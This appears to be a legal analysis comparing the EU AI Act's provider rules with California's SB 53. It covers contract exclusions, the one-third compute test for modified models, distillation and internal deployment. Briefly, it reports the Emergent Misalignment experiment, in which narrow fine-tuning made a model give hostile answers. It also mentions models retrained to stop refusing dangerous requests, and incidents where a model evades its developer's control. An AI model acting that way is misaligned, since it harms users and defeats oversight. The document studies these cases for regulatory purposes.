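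The date a model is placed on the market also sets its deadline for compliance. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, companies have until August 2, 2027 to make models comply if they placed them on the market before August 2, 2025. Newer models have had to comply from the start, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026. If a developer first sold a model in Europe in June 2025 and a new partner adopts it in December 2026, the developer still has until August 2, 2027.

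Under product law, each individual product, such as a toaster, is placed on the market separately. Because a model has no units to count, the European Commission treats it as the same model from the start of its large pre-training run through all later training by the provider or on its behalf. An updated version is therefore not a new model, and the developer doesn't place it on the market again.

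In the EU, the provider must keep a model's documentation up to date throughout the model's life. The documentation for companies that build on the model has to cover its intended tasks, so the provider would have to revise it if those tasks changed. The revised document would go to partners, not to the public. SB 53, by contrast, requires no updates to a published list of intended uses when it goes out of date.

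### Ways of supplying a model

A developer places a model on the market by supplying it through an API, through a cloud service or as a copy on a customer's own machines. Offering it in a public repository, a software library, a website's chatbot or a phone app also counts, and the Commission includes some internal use. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers and sells only the model's outputs has therefore placed the model on the market. Hawley and Blumenthal's US federal bill leaves that point open.

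The definitions also distinguish between two hosting arrangements. A developer that gives Amazon a model's weights so that Amazon can sell access is supplying the model for distribution. If Amazon is to serve European customers, that transfer may place the model on the market even before anyone uses it. A developer that rents servers to run its own service isn't supplying the model to the host, because the host receives nothing to distribute or use for itself.

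A developer that uploads its model to a repository run by another company remains the provider. The guidelines give no example of a cloud company that runs the model and charges for it, which is a more active role than storing files for download. The developer should still be the provider in that case, because the cloud company neither developed the model nor commissioned it.

Under the EU rule, a company that has a model built for it and markets it under its own name is the provider, and the company that trained it is not. Under SB 53, both might be frontier developers. If Apple commissioned a new model from Google and only Apple released it in Europe, Apple would be the provider. If Google instead let Apple use a version of Gemini, Google would be the provider because it would be supplying its own model. A heavily customised Gemini could fit either description, and a regulator would need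 to see the contract and the training history to decide which applies. Apple's executives say the company trained most of its new models itself, which would make Apple the provider of those models.

When a consortium commissions a model, the consortium's coordinator is usually the provider, though the consortium itself may be. The Commission leaves this to case-by-case assessment.

### When a partner builds the model into a product

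Many partners sell an AI system, such as a chatbot or a search engine, that contains another company's model. If the developer's first supply of the model on the EU market is to such a partner, that supply places the model on the market, and the developer is the model's provider. The partner may be the provider of the system.

The partner may instead receive the model outside the Union and sell a system containing it in Europe. The Commission treats the model as placed on the Union market once the system is placed there. The developer normally remains the model's provider, even if it has never dealt with a European customer.

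Suppose OpenAI gave a new model to Microsoft in the United States, and Microsoft used it in a preview of Bing that was open to Europeans. OpenAI would become the model's provider on the day the preview opened in Europe, and Microsoft would be the provider of the chat system. OpenAI would still be the model's provider if Microsoft kept OpenAI's name secret, because the Commission's examples don't depend on which name the public saw, and OpenAI would presumably have dealt with Microsoft under its own name. A lawyer might argue that the secrecy meant OpenAI had not placed the model on the market under its "own name", but that reading would let any developer escape the rule by leaving off a label.

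### Excluding Europe by contract

In this second situation, the developer is not the provider if it has excluded distribution and use of the model on the Union market "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must also cover building the model into systems meant for the Union. If a partner sells such a system in the Union anyway, the partner becomes the provider of the model. This rule fits the definition of "making available", because a developer that forbids sales in the Union has not supplied the model for distribution or use on that market.

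A developer can't use the exclusion to avoid its duties while keeping its European business. If it already sells the model to European customers, it has placed the model on the market, and a clause in a later contract doesn't change that. A contract that lets a partner sell in Europe and makes the partner responsible for compliance doesn't count as an exclusion either, because the developer would have to forbid those sales.

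Two licences from 2024, both older than the guidelines, differ in how fully they exclude the EU. Meta withheld rights to the image-reading models in Llama 3.2 from companies based in the EU, but allowed Europeans to use products containing those models. An American firm could build such a product and sell it in Europe, so Meta's terms fall short of a full exclusion. Tencent's licence for HunyuanVideo, a video generator, comes much closer to one because it doesn't apply in the EU and forbids licensees to use or distribute the model there.

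A developer might also formally ban European sales but still collect royalties on them. The guidelines don't cover this, but the Commission could reasonably argue that a ban is not unequivocal if the developer profits when it is broken. The Commission would need the companies' sales records to prove that the developer profited.

The best defence of the exclusion is that someone always remains responsible. The Commission wants every general-purpose model in use in the Union to comply with the Act, and if the developer is excluded, the partner becomes the provider. That meets the standard of completeness, but the partner may lack the information it needs to comply. A company that uses a model through an API would have to document the training process, data and energy consumption of a model it didn't build. If the model posed systemic risk, the company would also have to secure servers it doesn't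 run. Since the developer would not be a provider, it would have no provider's duty to help.

A defender of the rule could answer that a partner in this position should ask the developer for the documents and permission before launching in Europe, and stay out if the developer refuses. This is a fair answer for a large company with lawyers, but less convincing for a small firm that finds the ban in its supplier's terms after it has taken on European customers.

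The legal basis for making the partner responsible is also weaker than the guidelines suggest. A partner that buys access to a finished model has neither developed it nor had it developed, so it doesn't fit Article 3's definition of a provider. The Act has a separate importer role for AI systems from abroad, but it has no importer or distributor role for models. If the Commission fined a partner as a model's provider, the partner could argue at the Court of Justice that non-binding guidelines can't widen that definition. The Commission could reply that the Act would otherwise leave a model used in Europe without a provider, and a win for the partner would indeed leave nobody responsible for the model.

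The guidelines also cover only partners that build a system, not those that ignore the ban and resell plain access to the model in Europe.

### Duties for models and duties for systems

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the duties of model providers. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, and give other documentation to companies that build the model into their systems. They must also adopt a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training content and, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative in the EU. Providers of models with systemic risk must also notify the Commission, test the models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Providers that release a model under an open-source licence are exempt from some of the documentation duties, unless the model has systemic risk.

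The provider has to publish only one of these documents, the summary of training content. SB 53 requires developers to make more information public, through its transparency report, while the European rule requires them to give more to regulators and partners.

A system's provider has separate duties. It must design a chatbot so that people know they are dealing with an AI, and mark synthetic text, images, audio and video as artificial. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 to comply with the marking rule. A company that sells its own model inside its own product has both sets of duties.

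The Omnibus also changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider, or another company in the same corporate group, developed the model. It also supervises systems inside very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most of the rest. For a typical reseller, the Commission therefore oversees the developer's model, while a national authority oversees the reseller's product. Bing is an exception. The EU has designated it a very large search engine, so the AI Office would supervise its chat system even though Microsoft and OpenAI are separate companies.

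### Rebranding under Article 25

Article 25 of the Act makes a company a provider for putting its name on someone else's product only if the product is a high-risk AI system. High-risk systems include safety components in certain regulated products and software that screens job applicants. A company also becomes the provider if it substantially modifies a high-risk system, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. When a company only adds its name, it and the original provider may divide the duties differently by contract.

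The limit makes sense because a high-risk system has to pass a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. A company that puts its name on the system takes over responsibility for that compliance. A white-label chatbot that answers questions about parcel deliveries has no such assessment, so a company that puts its name on it has no comparable responsibility to take over. Article 25 also does not apply to a model on its own, however powerful it is.

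The Omnibus kept these triggers and the definitions of provider and placing on the market, but rewrote the original provider's duties to the new one. The original provider must now supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance, must explain known limitations and failure modes, and must give targeted access for testing. These duties do not apply if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. A supplier can therefore use a contract term to avoid helping the new provider, much as a developer can by excluding Europe.

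A separate paragraph requires the provider of a high-risk system to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access it needs. The European Union now expressly lists AI models among the things supplied, and companies that breach these duties to cooperate can be fined. A developer that sells a model for use in a hiring product therefore has to settle in writing what it will share with the product's provider.

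None of Article 25 applies yet. The Omnibus postponed it to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for systems in regulated products. Until the 2027 date, a company that puts its logo on another firm's hiring software doesn't become the software's provider under this article.

### A reseller's chatbot

For example, a software firm in Lisbon might sell a customer-service chatbot called Marta, which sends every question to Anthropic's API. Anthropic is the provider of Claude, but the firm is the provider of Marta under Article 3, without relying on Article 25, because it built the system and sells it under its own name. A phone company that uses Marta to answer its customers is a "deployer", the Act's word for an organisation that uses a system. In California, by contrast, the developer deploys the model by making it available.

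Small changes to the facts would change who is responsible for the system, but Anthropic would remain responsible for the model. If Anthropic had supplied a finished chatbot and the Lisbon firm had changed only the logo, Anthropic would be the provider of both the system and the model, and the firm would be a distributor. If the firm had ordered the chatbot to its own design, the firm would be the provider because it had the system developed. If the phone company started using Marta to screen job applicants after December 2, 2027, the phone company would become the provider of a high-risk system.

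The firm might also sell access to Claude under the name Marta-1 without building a product around it. Anthropic would remain the only provider, because the firm neither developed nor commissioned the model and the Act has no rebranding rule for models. A developer therefore can't pass on its duties by letting a reseller rename its model.

Across the six arrangements, the developer usually remains the provider of the model, while the provider of the system varies.

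| Arrangement | Provider of the model | Provider of the system |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct service | Developer | Developer |
| 2. Cloud copy | Developer | Whoever builds a product on the copy |
| 3. API resale | Developer | Reseller, if it built or ordered the product |
| 4. Hosted fine-tune | Developer, unless the customer changes the model greatly | Customer, if it builds a product |
| 5. Weight transfer | Developer, unless it excluded the Union or the partner changes the model greatly | Partner, if it builds a product |
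| 6. Open download | Developer, with the same exceptions | Whoever builds a product |

This makes some cases easier to judge from outside. For example, Anthropic is the provider of the Claude model in Agentforce 360 regardless of how Salesforce accesses it. Under the Commission's interpretation, Salesforce could become the provider of a modified Claude if it retrained the model using more than a third of the computation used to train the original.

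## When a modified model stops being the developer's

A fine-tuned model is partly the partner's work. The developer designed the model and paid for the expensive initial training, and the partner then changed some of the weights. If the partner has fine-tuned Claude to draft insurance letters, most people would still call the result Claude. But if it has spent months retraining the model to do chemistry, the developer's tests may no longer reflect what the model can do, and only the partner could write an accurate report. A disclosure rule based on how much a model has been modified has to set a threshold between these two cases.

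### The EU's one-third test

The AI Act doesn't specify when a modified model stops being the original developer's. A recital, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the law, mentions that companies may fine-tune general-purpose models into new ones. In its guidelines, the European Commission defines a downstream modifier as a company that alters a model and is neither the original provider nor acting for it. The Commission treats a downstream modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

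These properties are hard to measure, so the Commission offers a compute threshold as an "indicative criterion". Under it, the modifier becomes the provider if its own training used more than a third of the compute used to train the original model. When a customer fine-tunes through an API, the Commission first has to decide who made the change, and control of the weights may be an important factor.

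The Commission chose a fraction because the same training data takes more compute on a larger model. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover minor changes to very large models and miss major changes to small ones.

The Commission's annex estimates training compute for many language models as about 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters (the weights) and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, a third of which is 4 × 10^24. A partner that retrains the whole model would need about 6.7 trillion tokens to reach that figure. Since P is the same for both companies, the partner exceeds the one-third threshold if it trains on more than a third as many tokens as the developer did.

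### When the original figure is secret

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so a partner may be unable to calculate a third of it. If the partner can't be expected to know the figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold. This is a third of 10^25 operations (about 3.3 × 10^24) for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models.

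A partner that modifies a 100-billion-parameter model would have to train it on about 5.6 trillion tokens to reach 3.3 × 10^24 operations and become a provider. Fine-tuning on a billion tokens, which is already a large collection of company documents, uses only 6 × 10^20 operations, less than one five-thousandth of that amount.

For very large models, the fallback lets a developer change its partner's legal position by disclosing how much compute it used, even though the model stays the same. Suppose the developer used 9 × 10^25 operations and the partner adds 2 × 10^25. If the partner knows the developer's figure, its threshold is 3 × 10^25 and it is not a provider. If it cannot know or estimate the figure, its threshold drops to 3.3 × 10^24 and it is a provider. A careful partner would ask for the figure before signing the contract.

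The count is also open to dispute. For a model with systemic risk, it covers work that improves the model, including generating private synthetic data. A partner that has a model write 100 practice answers and trains on the best 10 must count the computation for all 100. The partner can leave out safety testing, failed experiments and the training of reward models (helper models that score answers). The Commission accepts estimates within a 30% margin of error, so a partner that reports 3 × 10^24 may have used 3.9 × 10^24 and passed the fallback threshold without knowing it.

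The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may reach the one-third compute threshold at present, but expects more to do so as companies spend more on them. Some evidence supports this. Hacker and Holweg's *The regulation of fine-tuning* cites an estimate that the later stages of training may have taken 40% of all the compute for o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason step by step. If so, those stages used two-thirds as much compute as the first stage. A partner that did as much further training on another company's base model would easily exceed the threshold.

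### What the new provider must document

A partner that becomes a provider can limit its technical documentation to the modification, including any new sources of training data. Its copyright policy and public summary of training content need to cover only the data the partner used itself. The original developer remains the provider of the original model, and the partner is the provider of the modified one.

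This limit makes the duties manageable, because a partner can't describe training that it never saw. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model does too. The partner must then notify the Commission within two weeks, giving its compute estimate to two significant figures and explaining how it made the estimate. It must also meet the other safety duties for models with systemic risk.

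The guidelines apply the limit only to documentation, copyright and training data, not to these safety duties. That seems right, since nobody can test only the chemistry knowledge that the partner added to a model. The Commission argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will change the risk. The partner can examine the finished model, but it may need the developer's earlier test results to judge what has changed.

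### Changes below a third

The guidelines don't make clear who is responsible for a modified version if the partner stays below the threshold. The partner normally isn't its provider. The developer is still the provider of the model it released, and if that model has systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing the risk throughout the model's life. But the Commission defines that life by the training that the provider does or has done on its behalf. For modifications by another company, the Commission says only that "different considerations apply".

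A developer could argue that it has no duty to assess a version it didn't make and may never have seen. The Commission could answer that any model outsiders can fine-tune carries the risk of harmful fine-tuning, so the developer should have assessed that risk before release. But that duty would cover fine-tuning in general and wouldn't require anyone to test a particular modified model before people use it.

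Hacker and Holweg describe a company that takes a model with systemic risk and fine-tunes it on hate speech. If only original providers had duties, the company would have none, and the developer would have none for a change it hadn't made. They use the example to argue that the Act must cover some downstream modifiers. The same gap could remain under the one-third threshold, because a dataset of hate speech could be far too small to reach it.

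Several small changes can also add up. Suppose one company trains a model further with 20% of the original compute and sells it to a second company, which adds another 20% and sells it to a third, which adds 20% more. The finished model has had 60% more training compute than the original, but each company added less than one-third of the original amount. The guidelines don't address such chains.

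Hacker and Holweg explain that, under the Commission's consultation draft, a modifier would also have become a provider with systemic-risk duties if its work took the combined compute past 10^25 operations for the first time. If a developer had used 9 × 10^24 operations and a partner added 2 × 10^24, the partner would have qualified. The published guidelines contain no such rule for modifiers, and 2 × 10^24 is only 22% of the original compute, so the modified model would be above the systemic-risk threshold but no provider would clearly have the matching duties.

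The Commission has some room to act in these cases because the one-third figure is only indicative. The actual test is whether a change makes a significant difference to systemic risk, and the Commission could argue that a smaller change did so. But a partner that had relied on the published figure would have a strong complaint, and the Court of Justice might agree.

### Cumulative compute in SB 53

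California has no equivalent of the one-third test. The outcome there depends on whether the partner becomes a frontier developer, and SB 53's definitions are hard to reconcile on this point.

The compute threshold for a frontier model is cumulative. In AGORA's copy of the act, the operations counted toward the 10^26 threshold include those used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* also describes the threshold as cumulative.

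The definition of a frontier developer concerns the company. It covers a person who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, if "the person has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the technical specifications in the definition of a frontier model.

In the earlier example, a developer trains a base model with 9 × 10^25 operations and a partner adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model, but the developer never trained a model above the threshold, and the partner used only a fifth of the required compute itself. If "the person has used" covers only a person's own compute, as it seems to, the model has no frontier developer under California law, and nobody has to publish a transparency report for it.

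The condition can also be read to make the partner the frontier developer of the finished model. The technical specifications include the cumulative counting rule, so a company might "use" the earlier compute by building on a model trained with it. This reading avoids the gap and fits the legislature's wish to cover the most advanced models.

The literal reading is still more convincing. A company doesn't ordinarily "use" computing power that another company consumed a year earlier. Even if the cumulative rule doesn't count the developer's compute toward the partner's total, it stops a developer from splitting its own training into stages and counting each one separately. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill describes its targets as companies that "harness an extraordinarily high amount of compute power", which fits the developer of a large base model better than a company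 that adapts one. The literal reading is also easier for a partner to apply, because the partner knows how much compute it used but may not know how much the developer used.

The condition serves a purpose on either reading, because the words "intends to use" cover a company that has started a large training run and hasn't finished it. This weakens an argument a lawyer might make for the literal reading, which is that the condition would be pointless if everyone who trained a frontier model met it.

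In New York and Illinois, the state might avoid the problem by treating the two companies as a single "person", a group acting in concert. That would require real cooperation on the training. A partner that downloads published weights and modifies them on its own isn't acting in concert with the developer.

### Airbnb and Cursor

The choice between these readings affects many companies that don't think of themselves as AI developers. Curl (2025), in *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them*, uses the example of Airbnb, which relies heavily on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If Airbnb fine-tunes a Qwen model for customer service and has to count the compute used to train the original model, it might become a frontier developer. Airbnb might not be able to check, because Alibaba hasn't disclosed how much compute it used.

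Curl thinks the act seems to require the cumulative count, but also sees a problem with the alternative. If companies didn't have to count the original training, firms such as Cursor, which makes a coding tool, or Harvey, which makes software for lawyers, could fine-tune open-weight models and offer near-frontier capabilities with little oversight.

Read literally, the act doesn't cover Airbnb, for a reason Curl doesn't discuss. Even if Airbnb's version of Qwen is a frontier model, Airbnb is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, enough compute, and a customer-service fine-tune would use far too little. Curl's worry about Cursor is therefore the serious one.

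Suppose a coding company starts with an open model that took 3 × 10^25 operations to train and adds 9 × 10^25 of its own, bringing the total above 10^26. In the EU, the company is clearly a provider, because it used three times as much compute as the original developer. In California, on the literal reading, it isn't a frontier developer, because its own share is just below the 10^26 threshold. It could sell the model under its own name without publishing a report or telling customers which model it started from.

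| Original compute | Partner adds | Is the partner a provider in the EU? | Is the partner a frontier developer under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^20 | No | Literal reading: no. Cumulative reading: yes |
| 9 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^25 | No, if it knows the original figure | Literal reading: no. Cumulative reading: yes |
| 3 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^25 | Yes | Literal reading: no. Cumulative reading: yes |

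The first row shows why the cumulative reading would be impractical. Every company that fine-tuned a frontier model on a billion tokens would become a frontier developer, and California would receive very many reports about minor changes.

As a compromise, Curl proposes that California count all the compute in a model but limit "frontier developer" to companies with a substantial AI development business, such as Google and Microsoft. That would leave out Airbnb and probably include the coding company. Curl admits that the word "substantial" would cause its own disputes. A bank with 300 machine-learning engineers, for example, could argue that its AI development business is substantial or that it isn't.

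Curl also expects California's Department of Technology to make this change, but the act only allows the department to recommend new definitions to the legislature. The department must consider whether companies can tell before they start training that the law will cover them, which favours a rule based on a company's own compute. Until the legislature acts, the attorney general and the courts must use the current wording.

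### Distillation

Distillation weakens the link between a model's abilities and its compute even more than fine-tuning does. A small "student" model that learns from the answers of a larger "teacher" can approach the teacher's performance with much less training. Curl warns that a developer could train a very large teacher, distil it into a student below 10^26 operations, and release only the student. Curl suggests counting the teacher's compute as part of the student's.

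SB 53's current text doesn't support counting a teacher model's compute toward a student trained separately on the teacher's answers. The cumulative rule covers changes to an earlier model, and such a student is a new set of weights. If the student instead starts from existing weights, the compute used to train those weights would count.

The act still covers the developer in Curl's example, because training the teacher makes it a frontier developer even if it never releases that model. A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and report to the state on risks from internal use. But the developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report on the student, which is the model people use. A partner that distils another company's model avoids more of the act's requirements, because it hasn't trained anything the act covers.

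The European Commission also doesn't count the teacher's training compute toward the student's. But Europe's thresholds are lower, so a distilled model can easily count as general-purpose itself, which makes the company that trained it the provider. Hacker and Holweg agree that distillation generally produces a new model, even if its answers closely match the teacher's. They would go further than the Commission on capabilities, presuming that a student of an above-threshold teacher has inherited the teacher's abilities unless there is evidence to the contrary. The Commission can reach a similar result for a particular model by designating it as having systemic risk, but it has to find out about the model first.

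### "Substantially modified"

SB 53 requires a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" frontier model but doesn't define the phrase. Each large frontier developer must explain in its own safety framework how it decides whether a model has changed enough to need a new report.

Two developers could therefore make the same change, reach different conclusions, and both comply with the law. One might use a compute threshold like the EU's, while another might retest the model and publish only if its dangerous capabilities had increased. The public can compare the published frameworks, and a large developer that rewrites its test must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. But the state has no common standard for judging whether a test is too lenient. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report on modified models but don't have to publish a framework,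 so they don't have to explain their test.

Letting developers choose the definition has some advantages, since they know their models best and a definition written in 2025 might already be out of date. But it also lets the company that would have to do the work decide when the work is necessary.

The bigger gap appears when a partner makes the change. Suppose a developer licenses the weights of a frontier model to a partner, which retrains the model so that it no longer refuses dangerous requests and then offers it to the public. The developer's framework covers its own models, and the developer doesn't deploy the new version. The partner does, but on the literal reading it isn't a frontier developer, so it doesn't have to report. The original report stays on the developer's website and describes a model that behaves quite differently from the partner's version.

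A hosted fine-tune could still count as the developer's model. The customer chooses the training examples, but the developer runs the altered model. Under a literal reading of the rule, the developer is making a modified version of its model available to a third party, so it would need a new report if the modification were substantial. A developer that hosts thousands of fine-tunes would want to say in its framework that customers' changes don't normally count as substantial. Testing some of the fine-tunes would give it better support for that claim.

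Incident reporting has a similar problem, because a frontier developer must report critical safety incidents involving "its frontier models", but the act doesn't settle whether a model is still the developer's after a partner has retrained it. The definition of an incident includes *unauthorised* modification of the weights that leads to death or injury. A partner licensed to modify the model is authorised, so its changes don't meet that part of the definition, even if they cause the same harm. The incident would have to qualify under another part, such as harm from a catastrophic risk.

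### How well compute measures a change

Experiments show that a small amount of fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour, contrary to what the one-third test assumes. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant supplied insecure code without warning the user. On selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. When the training examples included a harmless reason for wanting insecure code, such as a computer security class, the effect largely disappeared.

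If those examples averaged 500 tokens each, the dataset contained 3 million tokens. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on it once would take about 1.8 × 10^18 operations, less than a millionth of the EU's fallback threshold. Training on the computer security examples needed a similar amount of compute but produced a very different model, which also matters for a boundary rule.

The experiment shows that a partner can make the developer's safety tests unreliable at almost no cost. Hacker and Holweg draw the same conclusion from similar research and reject any rule that treats a fine-tune as minor merely because the dataset is small. The experiment doesn't show that small fine-tunes usually make models dangerous, because the researchers picked questions that brought out the effect and most business fine-tunes use ordinary data. It also didn't measure systemic risk as the Act defines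 it, since a model can be hostile without being able to help anyone build a weapon.

Compute has also become a weaker guide to capabilities. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published figures on Anthropic's pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training and doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article, Kaplan compared these losses with the models' scores on an index of general capability. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had nearly identical losses (0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149. GPT-4.5 had a much better loss of 0.876 but scored only 137.

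These figures suggest that most of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 came from what OpenAI did after the first stage. A partner with enough skill could do similar work on someone else's base model. The figures don't include the compute used in the later stage, so it is unclear whether such a partner would pass the one-third test. However, they show that a company can transform a model's capabilities without repeating the part of training that developers have traditionally spent the most on.

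Kaplan also revealed that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said some of them advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. If Anthropic's figures include all the operations that California's SB 53 counts, most of its 2026 models are not frontier models under that law, and releasing them doesn't require a transparency report.

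The problem of the missing frontier developer could arise in practice, because several of the best models available to partners may be below the threshold, and a partner's training could push one of them over it. McCandlish pointed out that a threshold of 10^26 can miss capable models, and since June Anthropic has proposed lowering it to 10^25 for large developers. Under the lower threshold, both companies in the example of 9 × 10^25 plus 2 × 10^25 would have used enough compute themselves. The developer would report on the base model and the partner on the modified one, if the partner was also large enough. The lower threshold still wouldn't cover a small fine-tune that removed a model's safeguards.

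### Designing around a threshold

Companies can try to stay below any published threshold. Hacker and Holweg expect firms to arrange their work and contracts to avoid becoming providers, and even advise them to do so, because providers have much heavier duties. A partner planning to use 35% of the original compute could improve its data and stop at 30%. It would save money, and the resulting model might differ just as much from the original.

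A partner could also narrow what the model can do. The Commission doesn't treat a model as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, even if its training took more than 10^23 operations. Hacker and Holweg objected when the consultation draft put coding models in this category, because code runs hospitals, banks and weapons. In the published guidelines, the Commission doesn't list coding among its examples of narrow tasks and counts code as a kind of text, so a coding company would have trouble using this exception.

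Other ways around the threshold work less well. A partner can't escape the EU test by hiring a contractor to do part of the training, since a company that has a model developed for it can count as a provider. Developers can't reset their compute count by training in stages, because both the EU and California add up the compute from each stage. Passing a model between independent companies is harder to stop, and distillation is harder still, because the rules don't count the teacher model's compute.

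Kaplan sees the same danger in OpenAI's proposal that developers pace their progress by limits on pretraining loss. A limit on one stage of training would encourage developers to do more in another, and they could easily manipulate the loss figure once a rule depended on it. Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of the finished model's capabilities. For a modified model, that would mean testing what the partner's version can do as well as counting the operations that produced it.

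### Judging a modification by its consequences

Hacker and Holweg propose a legal test of this kind for the EU. They would keep the one-third compute threshold and add a "consequence scan", a short structured review of what could go wrong because of the change. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, which engineers use to list the ways a product could fail and rank them by severity, likelihood and ease of detection. A partner would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan revealed a major new risk.

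Under the proposal, a manufacturer that fine-tuned a model on carefully checked machine data would normally remain a customer. A company that used a small dataset full of biased records could become a provider, because the model might start to discriminate when assessing people for housing or car insurance. A partner would take on the systemic-risk duties only if its change affected systemic risk. A change in other risks would bring only the ordinary duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

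Their test even covers changes that don't alter the weights. In retrieval-augmented generation, software looks up documents and gives them to the model along with the user's question. Hacker and Holweg would rarely treat this as a substantial modification, but they would make an exception for a system that, for example, retrieves files from a nuclear oversight agency. This exception is the least convincing part of the proposal. Under the definitions that Sun and colleagues recommend, retrieval software is part of the system, so adding it doesn't change the model. Rules for AI systems seem better suited to it, and Hacker and Holweg concede that those rules would probably apply in such cases anyway.

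The larger objection is that the partner would carry out the scan that decides its own duties. The partner would have a reason to find nothing, and two honest partners could disagree about what counts as a major risk. A small firm might not have anyone qualified to judge. The compute threshold avoids most of these disputes, which is probably why the Commission kept it. Hacker and Holweg accept that clarity matters and offer simpler procedures for small companies, but their test would still be harder to enforce than a compute threshold.

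However, the number fails in the cases where a new report would be most useful, as the insecure-code experiment shows. A consequence scan would at least require the partner to look for consequences. Hacker and Holweg want the developer to test the original model under standard conditions and the partner to test its own version in the setting where people will use it, so that the scan's conclusions are easier to check. If someone keeps a copy of the original, investigators can run both versions on the same questions and see which company's work caused a harmful answer.

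They also propose a database of general-purpose models and their modifications, which neither California nor the EU requires. Such a database would let a customer of the coding company find out which model the company's product was built on, and let that model's developer learn that the product existed.

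## Internal use and early access for partners

A public database of models and their modifications would still leave out any model that a developer uses only in-house. Developers do much of their own work with AI. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive that AI generates about 90% of the company's internal code. For internal use, SB 53 requires large developers to submit confidential risk summaries but not to publish a transparency report. It is unclear which duty applies when contractors, testers or favoured customers get a model before everyone else.

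### Two definitions of internal deployment

Kwon and Casper define internal deployment as making an AI system available for use "exclusively within the developing organization". *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by Stix and colleagues, uses nearly the same words. The system has to be doing real work, so a tool that engineers are still building doesn't count.

Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, deliberately depart from that definition. They call a model internally deployed if its developer uses it for "privileged tasks", which materially shape the developer's AI research, development or operational infrastructure. These tasks include machine learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. A model can meet this definition even if the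 developer also sells it to the public.

Charnock and colleagues argue that most concerns about internal use don't depend on whether outsiders have the model too. If Claude writes the code that trains its successor, a hidden flaw in that code can affect the successor, even if thousands of businesses also use Claude to write emails. They would call a model "unreleased" if nobody, or almost nobody, outside the developer can use it. Unreleased models pose a separate problem, because outsiders can't easily judge what the models can do or how much harm a thief could cause with them.

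| Use inside the developer | Available exclusively in-house? | Used for a privileged task? |
|---|---|---|
| An unreleased model writes training code | Yes | Yes |
| A model on general sale writes training code, in the form customers get | No | Yes |
| A model on general sale writes training code with its safeguards removed | Yes, if the altered version is a separate system | Yes |
| An unreleased model studies users' behaviour to choose what they see | Yes | Probably not |

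The disagreement is narrower than Charnock and colleagues suggest, because they write about models, while Kwon and Casper write about systems. A research agent built on Claude, with access to Anthropic's servers, is a different system from the Claude that customers use, and it can be exclusive to Anthropic even though the model isn't. Kwon and Casper evidently have such cases in mind, since their first example is Claude Code, a programming tool that Anthropic also sells, set up to reach a company's private code. They also describe "helpful-only" versions of models, which comply with any request and which developers often keep for their own research.

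The privileged-task definition is still better for disclosure. Under the exclusive definition, a developer could stop reporting on a system by giving one customer access to it, even if its own staff kept using it as before. The privileged-task definition does leave out sensitive work unrelated to building AI, such as analysing private user data. Charnock and colleagues expect this omission to matter little, since a developer will very probably use an unreleased model for privileged tasks as well.

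Their wording also leaves open whether a developer should report on another company's model. If Google's engineers used Claude to write training code for Gemini, a literal reading would include that use, because the task is privileged and takes place inside an AI developer. SB 53 would not require Google to report it, because the law covers only a developer's internal use of "its frontier models". Anthropic would have nothing to report as internal use either, because Google would be its customer.

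### What developers owe for internal use

SB 53 doesn't define "internal use", but the term most naturally covers any use by the developer's staff, including use of a model that is also on sale. The summary covers only catastrophic risk, which AGORA's copy of the act defines as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

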